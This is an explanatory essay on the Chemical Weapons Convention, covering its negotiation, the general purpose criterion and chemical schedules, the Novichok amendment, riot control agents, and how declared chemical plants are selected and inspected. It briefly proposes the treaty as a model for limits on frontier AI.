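# The Chemical Weapons Convention: a verified ban beside a civilian chemical industry, and its use as a model for limits on frontier AI

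## What does the convention ban, and how did states come to agree on it?

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty that forbids its members to make, hold or use chemical weapons and obliges them to destroy any they already have. Diplomats in Geneva finished the text in September 1992, governments began to sign it in Paris on 13 January 1993, and it entered into force on 29 April 1997. It now binds 193 states (in treaty language, States Parties). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, sends inspectors to check that they comply. UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, describes the convention as the first multilaterally negotiated agreement to eliminate a whole category of weapons of mass destruction under universal international control. The international control was new. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had already outlawed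 a whole category, but it has no inspectors.

### What a chemical weapon is

A chemical weapon harms people through toxicity, whereas an ordinary shell relies on blast and fragments. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* sorts the agents by their effect on the body. Choking agents such as chlorine and phosgene make the lungs fill with fluid. Blister agents such as sulfur mustard burn the skin, eyes and airways, and injure far more people than they kill. Blood agents such as hydrogen cyanide stop the body's cells from using oxygen. Nerve agents such as sarin and VX block an enzyme the nervous system needs, which overstimulates muscles and glands; a few milligrams of VX can kill. Riot control agents such as tear gas briefly irritate the eyes and airways. The convention allows police to use them but bans their use as a method of warfare.

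The legal definition of a chemical weapon includes any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for one, unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose and in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. This rule is called the general purpose criterion. The convention's three lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine only which ones states must declare and open to inspection.

Chemical weapons are much easier to make than nuclear ones, which require a large, specialised and costly industrial base. Chemical agents do not, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a background paper for the US Congress, because any country can buy suitable equipment commercially and nearly all the starting materials have lawful uses in pesticides, medicines, plastics and paints. It gave the example of thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink that is one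 chemical step away from mustard agent. *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper by the industry's world federation, the International Council of Chemical Associations, for a 2008 review of the treaty, accepted that a small laboratory could in theory produce agent but pointed out that military use also requires filling machines and storage tanks. Equipping an army is therefore harder than making a small amount of agent, though still much easier than enriching uranium.

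### A ban on use alone

Germany first used chlorine on the battlefield in 1915, and by 1918 the two sides had used seventeen agents. According to an OPCW (2020) fact sheet, they used about 124,200 tonnes in total, which killed more than 90,000 soldiers and blinded, disfigured or otherwise injured nearly a million others.

Public revulsion led to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans using poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war but not developing, producing or owning them. According to The Trench's *Geneva Protocol at 90*, a history of the agreement, people discovered in those same years that toxic chemicals serve both civilian industry and war. Part of the American chemical industry, which had made gas during the First World War, lobbied the Senate against ratifying even this limited ban, and the United States did not join until 1975.

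So the arsenals grew lawfully. Germany developed nerve agents before and during the Second World War, and both sides stockpiled thousands of tons of agent that they never used on European battlefields. The United States, the Soviet Union and their allies kept adding to their stockpiles through the Cold War. UNODA's *Chemical Weapons* estimates that 25 states were developing a chemical weapons capability by the 1970s and 80s.

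The ban on use did not hold either. Italy used gas in Ethiopia, Japan in China and Egypt in Yemen, but the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s, in which Iraq used chemical weapons on a large scale, did most to discredit the 1925 arrangement. The former OPCW official Trapp (2012), in *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, cites that war as the most recent proof that the Protocol could prevent neither the build-up of arsenals nor, in the end, their use. A rule against use alone starts to matter only when a state that already has the weapons, and is perhaps losing a war, decides whether to fire them. *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*, a 1989 Los Angeles Times report, linked the spread of the weapons in that decade to private sales that governments often could not control. A better ban would have to cover the factories that could supply weapons, most of which were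 making other products.

### Two decades of talks

Sweden put chemical and biological weapons on the agenda of the Geneva disarmament talks in 1968. States banned biological weapons first, in a 1972 convention, while the talks on chemical weapons dragged on. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making*, the former British official Walker (2022) counts some twenty years of discussion and negotiation before the final text. UNODA gives twelve years, and the International Council of Chemical Associations dates the formal start to 1984. The counts differ because discussion turned into negotiation only gradually.

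Some of the useful early work happened outside the official talks. Between 1970 and 1972 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute hosted experts from East and West who studied whether "phosphorus accountancy" could show that nobody was making nerve agents. From 1974 Pugwash, an international movement of scientists, ran workshops on chemical disarmament, and in the late 1970s it took participants round chemical plants in West Germany, the United States and Sweden. According to Trapp, Pugwash gave negotiators and experts an informal place to discuss questions that were not yet ready for formal negotiation, and it brought in people who knew how a plant runs.

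The talks sped up in 1984, when the United States submitted a draft convention. George Bush, then vice-president, told the Geneva conference that year that a ban would work only if each party had confidence that the others were keeping to it, which in practice meant inspection. *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons* attributes the faster progress late in the decade to the gas attacks of the Iran–Iraq war, and Walker adds the end of the Cold War as a cause. The end of the Cold War let the two largest holders of chemical weapons deal with each other directly. Bowman (2003), in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a briefing for Congress, lists a US–Soviet memorandum of understanding, signed in Wyoming in September 1989, and a bilateral agreement on destroying chemical weapons in June 1990. After that, negotiators of a global treaty no longer had to start by persuading the two countries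 to consider destroying their weapons.

During the Gulf War in 1991, Saddam Hussein threatened coalition forces with chemical attack. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, negotiators saw that they had limited time before interest in a ban faded. They settled the hardest remaining disputes, including how short-notice "challenge" inspections would work, and adopted the text on 3 September 1992.

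### Why the chemical industry said yes

The chemical industry fought the Geneva Protocol in the 1920s but later helped write its successor. In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 180 member companies owned more than 90 percent of American production capacity, endorsed a global ban. The Office of Technology Assessment convincingly attributes the change to self-interest. American companies no longer made chemical weapons, so a ban would not lose them any orders. They also preferred shaping a treaty to having a bad one imposed on them. And the public outcry over napalm and Agent Orange in Vietnam had taught them that military work could damage a company's reputation, and opposing a ban on poison gas would have damaged it more.

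The world's chemical producers were divided for years over letting inspectors into private plants, even though there was support for a ban in principle. That changed in September 1989, when companies and governments met on the subject for the first time at a conference in Canberra. Representatives of about 95 percent of the world's chemical production pledged to work for a ban that included the destruction of all stockpiles and weapons factories. According to the Los Angeles Times, the last holdouts were developing countries worried that a treaty would hold back their economies. Iran and Iraq joined the pledge, while Libya and Syria boycotted the meeting.

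Companies and governments then tested the inspection procedures. The American association ran seven full trial inspections at chemical facilities, which FAS's *Industry, business support CWC*, a pro-treaty alert from about 1997, called "test driving" the treaty. A United Nations list of conference papers for 1992 includes an Australian report on a trial at a plant in one of the lower-risk categories. An industry forum that grew out of the Canberra conference met regularly in Geneva, where its experts worked on the inspection procedures. The head of the American association's working group said they had managed "to bring the diplomats to reality". Industry also contributed to the treaty's Confidentiality Annex, which protects business information.

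Standfield (2021), in *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention*, also attributes managed access to industry's worries. These rules let an inspected site guard its secrets while still showing inspectors what they need to see. Standfield probably overstates industry's role. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that American negotiators often talked about trade secrets when the much greater problem was shielding military and intelligence sites from foreign inspectors.

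The chemical companies wanted inspections to cover more plants than governments did. In June 1991 the American association and its foreign counterparts urged negotiators to open every plant capable of producing agents or their ingredients to random inspection, not just the plants that handled known dual-use chemicals, which were mostly in Western countries. Any one plant would be unlikely to get a visit, but a cheat could not hide in an ordinary factory, and Western firms would no longer carry nearly all the burden. Negotiators extended inspections to more plants, though not as many as industry had asked. The United States had second thoughts because the proposal would have covered sensitive military facilities, and some developing countries wanted to spare their young chemical industries.

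The International Council of Chemical Associations later described the industry's support for the convention as "full and unconditional" throughout. The Office of Technology Assessment reported at the time that the endorsement depended on careful inspection procedures. Its account deserves more trust because it was written while the companies were still bargaining over the American law that would put the treaty into effect.

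By 1997, when the US Senate took up ratification, the large producers were lobbying hard for the treaty, partly to protect their exports. The treaty restricts trade with countries outside it, and the association's president, Fred Webber, warned in a letter quoted in FAS's *Business backs the CWC* that staying out could cost hundreds of millions of dollars in overseas sales. In another bulletin on the FAS site, an industry executive complained that senators kept acting surprised that he supported the treaty.

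Opponents drew the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) argued that government-sponsored trial inspections had shown how companies would lose confidential information, that as many as 8,000 firms might face new reporting duties, and that most of those firms didn't know it. The last point has some merit. The association represented most of the industry's capacity but only a small fraction of its companies, and the Office of Technology Assessment had expected the paperwork to burden small firms more heavily. The complaint about trade secrets proved weaker. Eleven years into inspections, the International Council of Chemical Associations reported no major problem with how the OPCW's staff handled confidential information.

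### What members must do, and who checks

According to the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute, 130 states signed the convention at the opening ceremony in Paris. Stock's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* records that a preparatory commission was at work in The Hague within a month. The treaty needed 65 ratifications, which observers expected by mid-1994. Hungary became the 65th state to ratify in the autumn of 1996, and the convention took effect 180 days later.

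Article I, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *CWC Treaty* page, sets out the core duties. Each State Party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to:

- develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or keep chemical weapons, or transfer them to anyone;
- use them, or make military preparations to use them;
- help or encourage anyone else to do what the treaty forbids.

Each member state must also destroy its chemical weapons, including any it abandoned on another member's territory, and destroy or convert the factories that made them. It must declare its weapons and relevant industrial activities, and accept inspection. These duties are the same for every member, unlike those in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has one set of rules for five recognised nuclear powers and another for everyone else. There are several competing explanations for why governments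 agreed to give up chemical weapons entirely.

The OPCW has three organs. The Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a seat, adopts the regulations. The Executive Council, made up of 41 elected member states, governs from day to day. The Technical Secretariat, the staff led by a Director-General, compiles the declarations and carries out the inspections. The treaty binds governments and not companies, so each member must pass laws that require private plants to submit declarations. Each must also set up a National Authority, an office that collects data from companies, passes them to the OPCW in The Hague and makes sure inspections can go ahead.

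As of September 2025, four states had not joined the convention, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a paper for a UN conference. Israel had signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had done neither.

### The weapons went and the industry stayed

The same OPCW paper reports that members have destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons they declared. Of the 97 weapons factories they declared, they demolished 74 and converted 23 to peaceful work. Meanwhile the civilian chemical industry grew. The United States alone had roughly 20,000 chemical plants when the treaty opened for signature, and by 2008 world output exceeded 2.85 trillion dollars a year. Much of the equipment, many of the ingredients and most of the knowledge behind the destroyed weapons are still in daily use, and the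 treaty was never meant to remove them. The ban therefore has to last while the means of undoing it remain on every continent. This is also why the convention comes up in debates about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, since a limit on those would also have to coexist with a large civilian industry.

Verified zero means that no state keeps any weapon of a given class and outside inspectors check that this is so. The convention aims for verified zero but has not fully reached it while four states remain outside. Latent capacity means the plants, skills and materials that are held for civilian purposes but could be used to make the banned weapon. Breakout is a state's move, open or secret, from latent capacity to a usable weapon. Reconstitution means rebuilding a type of weapon after its abolition, and it can start from a civilian plant that inspectors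 had no reason to close.

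## How can a treaty ban a weapon made from ordinary industrial chemicals?

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention made the ban depend on what a chemical is for. Outlawing a fixed list of poisons would have closed lawful plants. Phosgene, for example, was one of the main causes of gas deaths in the First World War, but factories now use it to make plastics. A state could also have evaded a list by developing a poison that was not on it. The treaty does include lists of chemicals, but they serve a separate function.

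### Purpose, type and quantity

Article II of the convention contains the general purpose criterion, under which toxic chemicals and their precursors count as chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for "purposes not prohibited" and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A toxic chemical is any chemical, whatever its origin, that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on living processes. A precursor is any ingredient used at any stage of making one. The definition of a chemical weapon also covers shells, bombs and other devices designed to release such chemicals, and equipment designed for use with those devices. Each part counts on its own, so the definition includes both an empty shell built for nerve agent and a drum of nerve agent with no shell.

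Article II permits four kinds of purpose:

- peaceful work, such as industry, farming, research and medicine;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, such as testing gas masks;
- military uses that do not depend on toxicity, such as burning a poisonous rocket fuel;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

A holder must pass both the purpose test and the quantity test. If a government says it needs 500 tonnes of sarin to test gas masks, the purpose is permitted, but no laboratory needs that much, so the stock is a chemical weapon. A few grams intended for an assassination are also a chemical weapon, because that purpose is prohibited.

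This test does not depend on a list. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, which contains the schedules, notes that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". In its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, which the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero published in late November 2026, the British government called it highly likely that epibatidine killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024. It blames Russia, which denies killing him. Epibatidine, a toxin that chemists first found in the skin of a frog, appears on no schedule, but if the British account is right, it was still a chemical weapon.

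### What the three lists are for

Walker (2024) recalls in *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention Negotiations and Implementation* that monitoring every civilian chemical site that might help a secret weapons programme was neither practical nor politically achievable. The treaty's schedules, which determine what states must declare, therefore list the chemicals most worth monitoring.

| Schedule | Reasons for listing a chemical | Lawful use | Examples |
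|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It has a history as a weapon, resembles a listed agent, is toxic enough to serve as one, or is the last ingredient before one | Little or none | Sarin, VX, sulfur mustard, ricin |
| 2 | It is toxic enough to serve as a weapon, or is important in making a listed agent | Some, but not in large commercial quantities | BZ (an incapacitating drug), thiodiglycol |
| 3 | It has a history as a weapon, is toxic enough to serve as one, or is important in making a listed agent | Often in large commercial quantities | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide |

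The schedules rank chemicals by lawful use as well as by danger. Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide were both used as war gases, but they are on the schedule with the lightest rules because industry needs them in bulk. States have no fixed formula for weighing the criteria.

Small activities often fall below the reporting thresholds. British guidance, the UKNA's *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025), requires an advance declaration only from sites that will make more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in the coming year. The lists cover far more chemicals than they have entries, though, because one entry can include a whole family of related molecules. Member states had declared 2,236 scheduled chemicals by the end of 2023, according to the *Handbook on Chemicals* page of India's national authority for the convention (NACWC).

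Schedule 1 comes closest to an outright ban on named substances. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reproduces its rules. A state may hold these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, which leaves out the industrial, agricultural and police uses that Article II otherwise allows. Its total stock may never exceed one tonne, and it may not acquire more than one tonne in a year. Within that total, the rules depend on where production takes place:

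- A state may run one "single small-scale facility". No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, and all the vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres between them.
- One other facility may make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes.
- Further facilities may each make between 100 g and 10 kg a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals.
- Laboratories making less than 100 g a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals need not declare it, and inspectors do not visit them. This exemption does not extend to protective work.

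For every facility above the 100 g threshold, the government must report the past year's production, forecast the next year's, and state the purpose of each chemical. Inspectors then check that the quantities match what those purposes require.

A few milligrams of VX can kill, so the one-tonne cap does little against an assassin or a terrorist group. But it keeps a state far below the scale on which armies used gas in the First World War.

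These strict rules have an exception for medical use. Governments must normally notify the OPCW 30 days before sending any Schedule 1 chemical abroad. The wait was inconvenient for shipments of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison with diagnostic uses, so since October 1999 governments have been able to send up to 5 milligrams of it for medical or diagnostic purposes with notice on the same day.

### Chlorine, sarin and an ink solvent

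Chlorine is not on any of the Convention's schedules. Waterworks disinfect drinking water with it, and chemical companies use large quantities of it to make plastics and other products. The gas also burns the lungs, so it is a toxic chemical under Article II. A cylinder of it at a waterworks is lawful because it has a peaceful purpose and the amount matches the volume of water the plant treats. Nobody has to declare the cylinder under the Convention.

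Suppose soldiers take that cylinder to fill a bomb. The chlorine has not changed, but it is now a chemical weapon, even before anyone drops it, because it is meant to harm people by poisoning them. A bomb casing designed to release it is a chemical weapon too. The equipment that fills the bomb becomes a "chemical weapons production facility", which the state must declare and then destroy or convert. The factory that made the chlorine does not become one, because Article II treats a plant making an unscheduled chemical as a weapons factory only if the country has no lawful use for more than one tonne of that chemical a year. Syria used chlorine as a weapon during its civil war.

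Chlorine seems to fit the criteria for Schedule 3, since armies have used it as a weapon and industry makes it in bulk. The negotiators probably left it off because declarations from so many producers would have overwhelmed the inspectors.

The same test is easy to apply to sarin, a Schedule 1 nerve agent with no industrial use. No permitted purpose would explain making fifty tonnes of it. A defence laboratory may make 50 grams to test gas detectors, but its government must declare this, because the exemption for small amounts does not cover protective work.

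Thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 ink solvent that is one chemical step from mustard agent, is harder to judge. A company that buys a few tonnes to make ink is within the rules. If a defence ministry buys the same amount to make mustard agent, the solvent is already a chemical weapon, because Article II covers precursors as well as finished agents. An inspector could not tell the two stocks apart from the drums alone. He would have to find out who bought the solvent, what the buyer makes and whether the buyer's output accounts for the amount used.

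### Novichok and the first change to the lists

In March 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy who had worked for Britain, with a nerve agent from the Novichok family. The Soviet Union had developed these agents during the Cold War, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, and the OPCW confirmed that one was used in Salisbury. The Convention's schedules did not include them.

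The attack was a use of chemical weapons despite the gap in the schedules, since no permitted purpose covers poisoning a man at his home. The gap did affect monitoring, because the one-tonne cap and the special declarations apply only to Schedule 1 chemicals. A state could therefore have made Novichok agents for defensive research without reporting them under those rules.

The treaty's drafters expected science to produce new agents, and Walker explains that they included a simplified procedure for changing the schedules. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that the United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a joint proposal on 16 October 2018. According to TribLive's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list*, Russia at first objected, then relented after making its own proposal. The member states adopted both proposals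 by consensus on 27 November 2019. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) lists three new families of chemicals and one single chemical in this amendment, the first to the schedules since 1997. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, almost twenty months after the first proposal and more than two years after the attack. The OPCW (2020) explained in a note to members that the existing Schedule 1 declaration rules applied to the new entries from that date.

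A treaty that banned only listed chemicals would have left Novichok legal until it was added to the list, and would have given any state with such an agent a reason to delay the update. Under the general purpose criterion, a delay leaves inspectors with less information but doesn't make the weapon legal. The same applies to any poison that chemists or AI systems design in future.

### Tear gas and knock-out drugs

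Law enforcement is the loosest of the permitted purposes. Article II defines a riot control agent as an unscheduled chemical that quickly causes irritation or disabling effects, which disappear soon after exposure ends. Arms Control Law's *From irritant to tear-gas*, a history of how governments came to treat some toxic agents as non-lethal, says the ban on using these agents "as a method of warfare" ended the argument over whether they are exempt in war. The usual military reason for the rule is that soldiers who see a cloud drifting towards them cannot tell tear gas from nerve agent, and may retaliate with something worse.

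The tests of type and quantity also apply to riot control agents. Hand-thrown tear gas grenades in a police store are normal, but howitzer shells filled with the same chemical are a chemical weapon, even if the army calls them riot equipment, because police do not use artillery for crowd control. However, governments must declare only the name and structure of each riot control agent they hold, not the quantity, so a suspiciously large stock would not show up in a declaration.

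The phrase "method of warfare" leaves some room for argument. A 1975 American executive order lets the president approve tear gas for certain defensive military uses, such as rescuing downed aircrew or controlling rioting prisoners of war, and the United States kept this policy when it joined the convention. The dispute over Ukraine is less about wording. The British statement of November 2026 endorsed a Ukrainian national report that Russian forces are using riot control agents on the battlefield. If the findings are correct, this use plainly violates the rule.

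In 2002 Russian forces ended a hostage siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an anaesthetic gas related to the painkiller fentanyl. The gas killed more than 120 hostages. Russia could describe this as law enforcement, and the convention does not define the term. IDSA (2018), an article on riot control agents, reported that no OPCW policymaking organ had yet addressed the nature and scope of law enforcement under the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Perilous Paths* describes the worry that there is no clear line between police work, counterinsurgency and low-level conflict, so a weapon developed for hostage rescue could end up in a war.

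In December 2021 the member states closed part of the gap by adopting an understanding that spraying aerosols of drugs that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. They adopted it by vote, against Russian opposition, and did not amend the treaty, so states that voted against it can dispute how far it binds them. Walker recalls that states could not even agree on criteria for judging whether a rusty old shell was still usable, and that some governments see a proposed definition as an attempt to narrow their obligations.

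### Can an inspector check a purpose?

The weakness of the general purpose criterion is that it depends on intent. An inspector can identify the chemical in a tank but not what the government that owns it plans to do with it. Those plans can also change overnight, so a lawful stock can become a weapon without any physical change.

Protective work makes the problem worse, because research on defence against a poison can look much like research on using it. According to a paper that the OPCW (2023) posted before its fifth review conference, such work on toxins can have benign or malign applications, and the annual reports that states must make on their protective programmes are a way to prevent misperceptions. These reports help honest states show their good faith but do much less to expose violations.

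The best answer is that the purpose of making a chemical leaves traces. The treaty's drafters turned many of these into things inspectors can count or measure, such as the size of a reaction vessel or the gap between forecast and actual production. Other traces turn up in business records. A firm that buys a precursor should have customers for whatever it makes from it. A chemical for sale normally sits in commercial drums and tankers, with invoices, while finding it in munitions is close to proof that it was meant as a weapon.

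National authorities can go further than international inspectors in judging intent. The convention requires each member to make the ban part of its own criminal law, and police and courts routinely judge intent using witnesses, messages and search warrants. But applying such a broad definition to individuals has risks. American prosecutors used the law that implements the convention against a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's car door and letterbox, giving the rival a minor burn on the thumb. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not cover such a local crime.

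Quantity is strongest as evidence of a weapons purpose when a chemical has few lawful uses, so tonnes of sarin are enough to show that purpose without other proof of intent. It is weak evidence for a bulk chemical like chlorine, because a country with a large water industry can justify thousands of tonnes and would hardly notice the loss of a few. For such chemicals, the criterion gives little early warning and serves mainly as a rule for judging an attack after it happens. An army planning to use chlorine on a large scale would still need munitions, filling equipment and trained crews, which are harder to explain than the gas, but inspectors can find these only at sites they have a right to enter.

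## How are chemical plants inspected, and what happens if a site is never declared?

Article VI of the convention lets members make and use toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes, but requires them to declare the plants that do so and admit inspectors. For example, an ink factory might use about 12 tonnes a year of the solvent thiodiglycol, a mustard agent precursor. Even if its owners have never thought about weapons, somebody could divert the solvent, so the factory has to account for it every year, and inspectors from The Hague will probably visit eventually.

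### What the factory has to declare

Whether a plant must be declared or can be inspected depends on which chemicals it handles and in what quantity. For a Schedule 2 precursor such as thiodiglycol, a state must declare any site with a plant that made, processed or consumed more than one tonne in any of the last three years, or is expected to next year. Above ten tonnes, the site is also open to inspection. The treaty's Verification Annex, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets the thresholds for every type of site.

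| Type of site | State must declare it above | OPCW may inspect it above | Notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any amount at the single small-scale facility or the protective facility; 100 g a year elsewhere | Every declared facility | 24 hours | No limit |
| Schedule 2, BZ | 1 kg | 10 kg | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne | 48 hours | 96 hours |
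| Schedule 2, precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 (production only) | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other plants, all discrete organic chemicals together | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other plants, one chemical with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

*Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the UK National Authority's guide for British firms, is the source for the notice period and open-ended visits at Schedule 1 sites. The 24 hours' notice for these sites is measured to when the team lands in the country, while notice for other sites is measured to when the team arrives at the plant.

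The last two rows cover "other chemical production facilities", which need not make anything on the schedules. A discrete organic chemical is, roughly, any single identifiable carbon compound. The treaty singles out those with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, presumably because the classic agents contain these elements (phosphorus and fluorine in sarin, sulphur in mustard). These plants are included because a production line that makes a pesticide one month could make something else the next. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt.

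The ink factory sends its figures to its National Authority, and the government must file them in The Hague within 90 days of the end of the year. A forecast is due 60 days before the new year starts, and the government must report any additional planned work at least five days before it begins. The declaration for a Schedule 2 site covers what each plant does, whether it is dedicated to one job or can switch, its capacity, how much of the chemical it made, used, imported and exported, and for what purposes. A Schedule 3 producer reports tonnages only in broad bands, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. An ordinary organic chemical site reports its name, owner, address, main activities, number of plants and a tonnage band, but does not have to name its products. The OPCW therefore starts with the least information about some of the most versatile plants it monitors.

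Firms below the thresholds are still counted in the national totals that governments report for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. Britain includes every firm in its totals, however small the amount. In 2025, 253 British organisations reported for the totals and there were 76 full declarations, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). The UK National Authority's guidance notes explain that reporting for the totals does not by itself open a firm to inspection.

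Some governments file late. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 72 states that had filed for 2025 by the deadline of 31 March 2026, including six that reported having nothing to declare. For 2024, 21 states with something to declare missed the deadline, and Kuwait's declaration arrived on 30 March 2026, almost a year overdue. By then, 101 of the 193 members had filed for 2024. Most of the other 92 are probably small economies without a relevant industry, but a state that has never surveyed its factories would also file nothing.

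### Who gets a visit

A newly declared Schedule 2 site that is large enough for inspection must get an initial visit within a year. Inspectors use the visit to assess the site's risk, based on how toxic its chemicals are, how much of them it stores, what the plant could produce, and how easily it could be converted to make, store and fill toxic chemicals. That assessment determines how often they return, and the timing must be unpredictable. No site gets more than two routine visits a year.

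A computer selects Schedule 3 sites and other chemical plants for inspection at random, with weights for geographical spread and for what the OPCW knows about each site. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the number of these inspections a state can receive each year is limited to three plus 5 percent of its declared sites of both types, with a maximum of 20. That maximum applies to any country with more than 340 such sites, so beyond that point each plant's chance of inspection falls as the industry grows. India received exactly 20 inspections across both types of site in 2014 and again in 2017, according to the year-by-year table in its National Authority's *Verification*.

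By the end of August 2025, according to the OPCW, its staff had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, or about 170 a year since 1997. The usual number before the Covid-19 pandemic was 241 a year, according to the Indian delegation's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025). Members planned only 210 for 2026. India objected to the cut, although its own plants had received 22 visits in 2023. The two-year budget restores the figure of 241 for 2027, which the UK government welcomed in its *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*. That figure is still at risk, because the OPCW ran short of money in 2026. A list of papers in CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents* shows that the Executive Council was dealing with a new draft budget for 2027 that October.

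### The odds of a visit

Suppose a country has N sites and receives n visits a year, with every site equally likely to be chosen. The probability that a given site is not visited is 1 − n/N in any one year and (1 − n/N)^k over k years. Its chance of at least one visit in k years is therefore 1 − (1 − n/N)^k.

We can apply the formula to British figures. In 2025, 66 organisations declared plants making organic chemicals, and three of those plants were inspected. Assuming one site per organisation, each had about a 4.5 percent chance of inspection that year. The rate from 2015 to 2025 was higher, even with the pandemic, at 47 inspections against 864 yearly declarations, or 5.4 percent. For the whole world, the table uses a round 5,000 sites open to inspection, which is a guess at the order of magnitude and not an OPCW count.

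| Case | Chance per year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British organic chemical sites, 2025 rate (3 of 66) | 4.5% | 21% | 37% | 61% |
| The same sites, average rate for 2015–2025 | 5.4% | 24% | 43% | 67% |
| A country with 1,000 such sites, at the ceiling of 20 visits | 2.0% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| World, 210 visits among an assumed 5,000 sites | 4.2% | 19% | 35% | 58% |
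| World, 241 visits among an assumed 5,000 sites | 4.8% | 22% | 39% | 63% |

On these figures, the cut from 241 visits to 210 lowers coverage over ten years by about four percentage points, a smaller loss than the Indian protests might suggest. The low odds of inspection in a country with a very large industry matter more, and a bigger budget would not change them because the treaty sets the ceiling. The world rows also overstate the odds for an ordinary plant, because Schedule 1 and 2 sites receive more than their share of the visits.

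Under weighted selection, each site has its own yearly chance of inspection instead of n/N. If a British plant's characteristics make it three times as likely to be drawn as the average, its ten-year chance rises from 37 to 77 percent. A plant with a third of the average chance drops to 14 percent. Weighting also reduces the number of different sites visited, because inspectors return more often to the same ones. Avoiding repeats increases that number, and the UK National Authority says the OPCW's selection takes account of whether and when inspectors last visited a site. If the OPCW never repeated a visit, ten years at the 2025 rate would reach 30 of the 66 plants, or 45 percent.

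The ink factory can expect more frequent inspections. The British guide gives an average gap between visits of three to four years for Schedule 2 sites and two to three for Schedule 1. But the government's tables show 11 visits to British Schedule 2 sites from 2016 to 2025, against 105 yearly declarations, which is closer to one visit per site per decade. Some of those sites will have been below the inspection threshold, and the pandemic prevented any visits in at least one year, but the guide's figure is probably optimistic.

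Inspectors may also miss a violation when they visit. If they spotted only half of all violations, a violating plant inspected at the 2025 British rate would have about a 20 percent chance of being caught within ten years.

### Inside the gate

The National Authority telephones the ink factory as soon as it hears from The Hague, and the factory has at least 48 hours to prepare. Two to four inspectors land at an airport designated by Britain. Officials there check their United Nations passports and their mandate, which the Director-General has signed, then break the seals on the equipment bags and compare the contents with an approved list. Britain has 12 hours to get the team to the plant. Two British officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down go with the inspectors.

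Company staff then give a briefing of up to three hours, which is important because the inspectors arrive knowing little about how the plant works. The inspectors may tour the site before agreeing an inspection plan. During the inspection, they ask to see the plant that uses thiodiglycol, and usually the control room, warehouses, laboratories, waste treatment and any disused plant. They also ask to see the first aid room and the fire station. British firms are told to expect questions about special safety features, air filtration, detectors and the medicines on hand, presumably because an ink factory has no use for nerve agent detectors or a large stock of antidotes.

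The rest of the work is bookkeeping. The inspectors draw up a mass balance, which checks that everything that came in either went out or is still there:

opening stock + purchases + production = consumption + sales + waste and losses + closing stock

Suppose the ink factory began the year with 2 tonnes of thiodiglycol and bought 12. It used 11.5 tonnes, lost 0.3 in waste and ended with 2.2, so all 14 tonnes are accounted for. If the tank held only 1.7 tonnes, half a tonne would be missing, and the inspectors would go through invoices, delivery notes and batch records until someone explained the gap. They check three years of records at Schedule 1 and 2 sites and one year at the rest. At ordinary organic chemical plants, they verify only the total output.

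The treaty gives inspectors weaker rights at lower-risk sites. At a Schedule 2 plant, the state must provide access to records, as appropriate, to show that nobody has diverted the chemical. At a Schedule 3 or other plant, the team sees records only if it and the host state agree that this would help. India's National Authority's *Chemical Industry Inspections*, an old training manual for escort officers, describes inspections of other chemical plants as "usually in the nature of a site tour". Inspectors have 24 hours at these plants and aim in particular to confirm that the site makes no Schedule 1 chemical.

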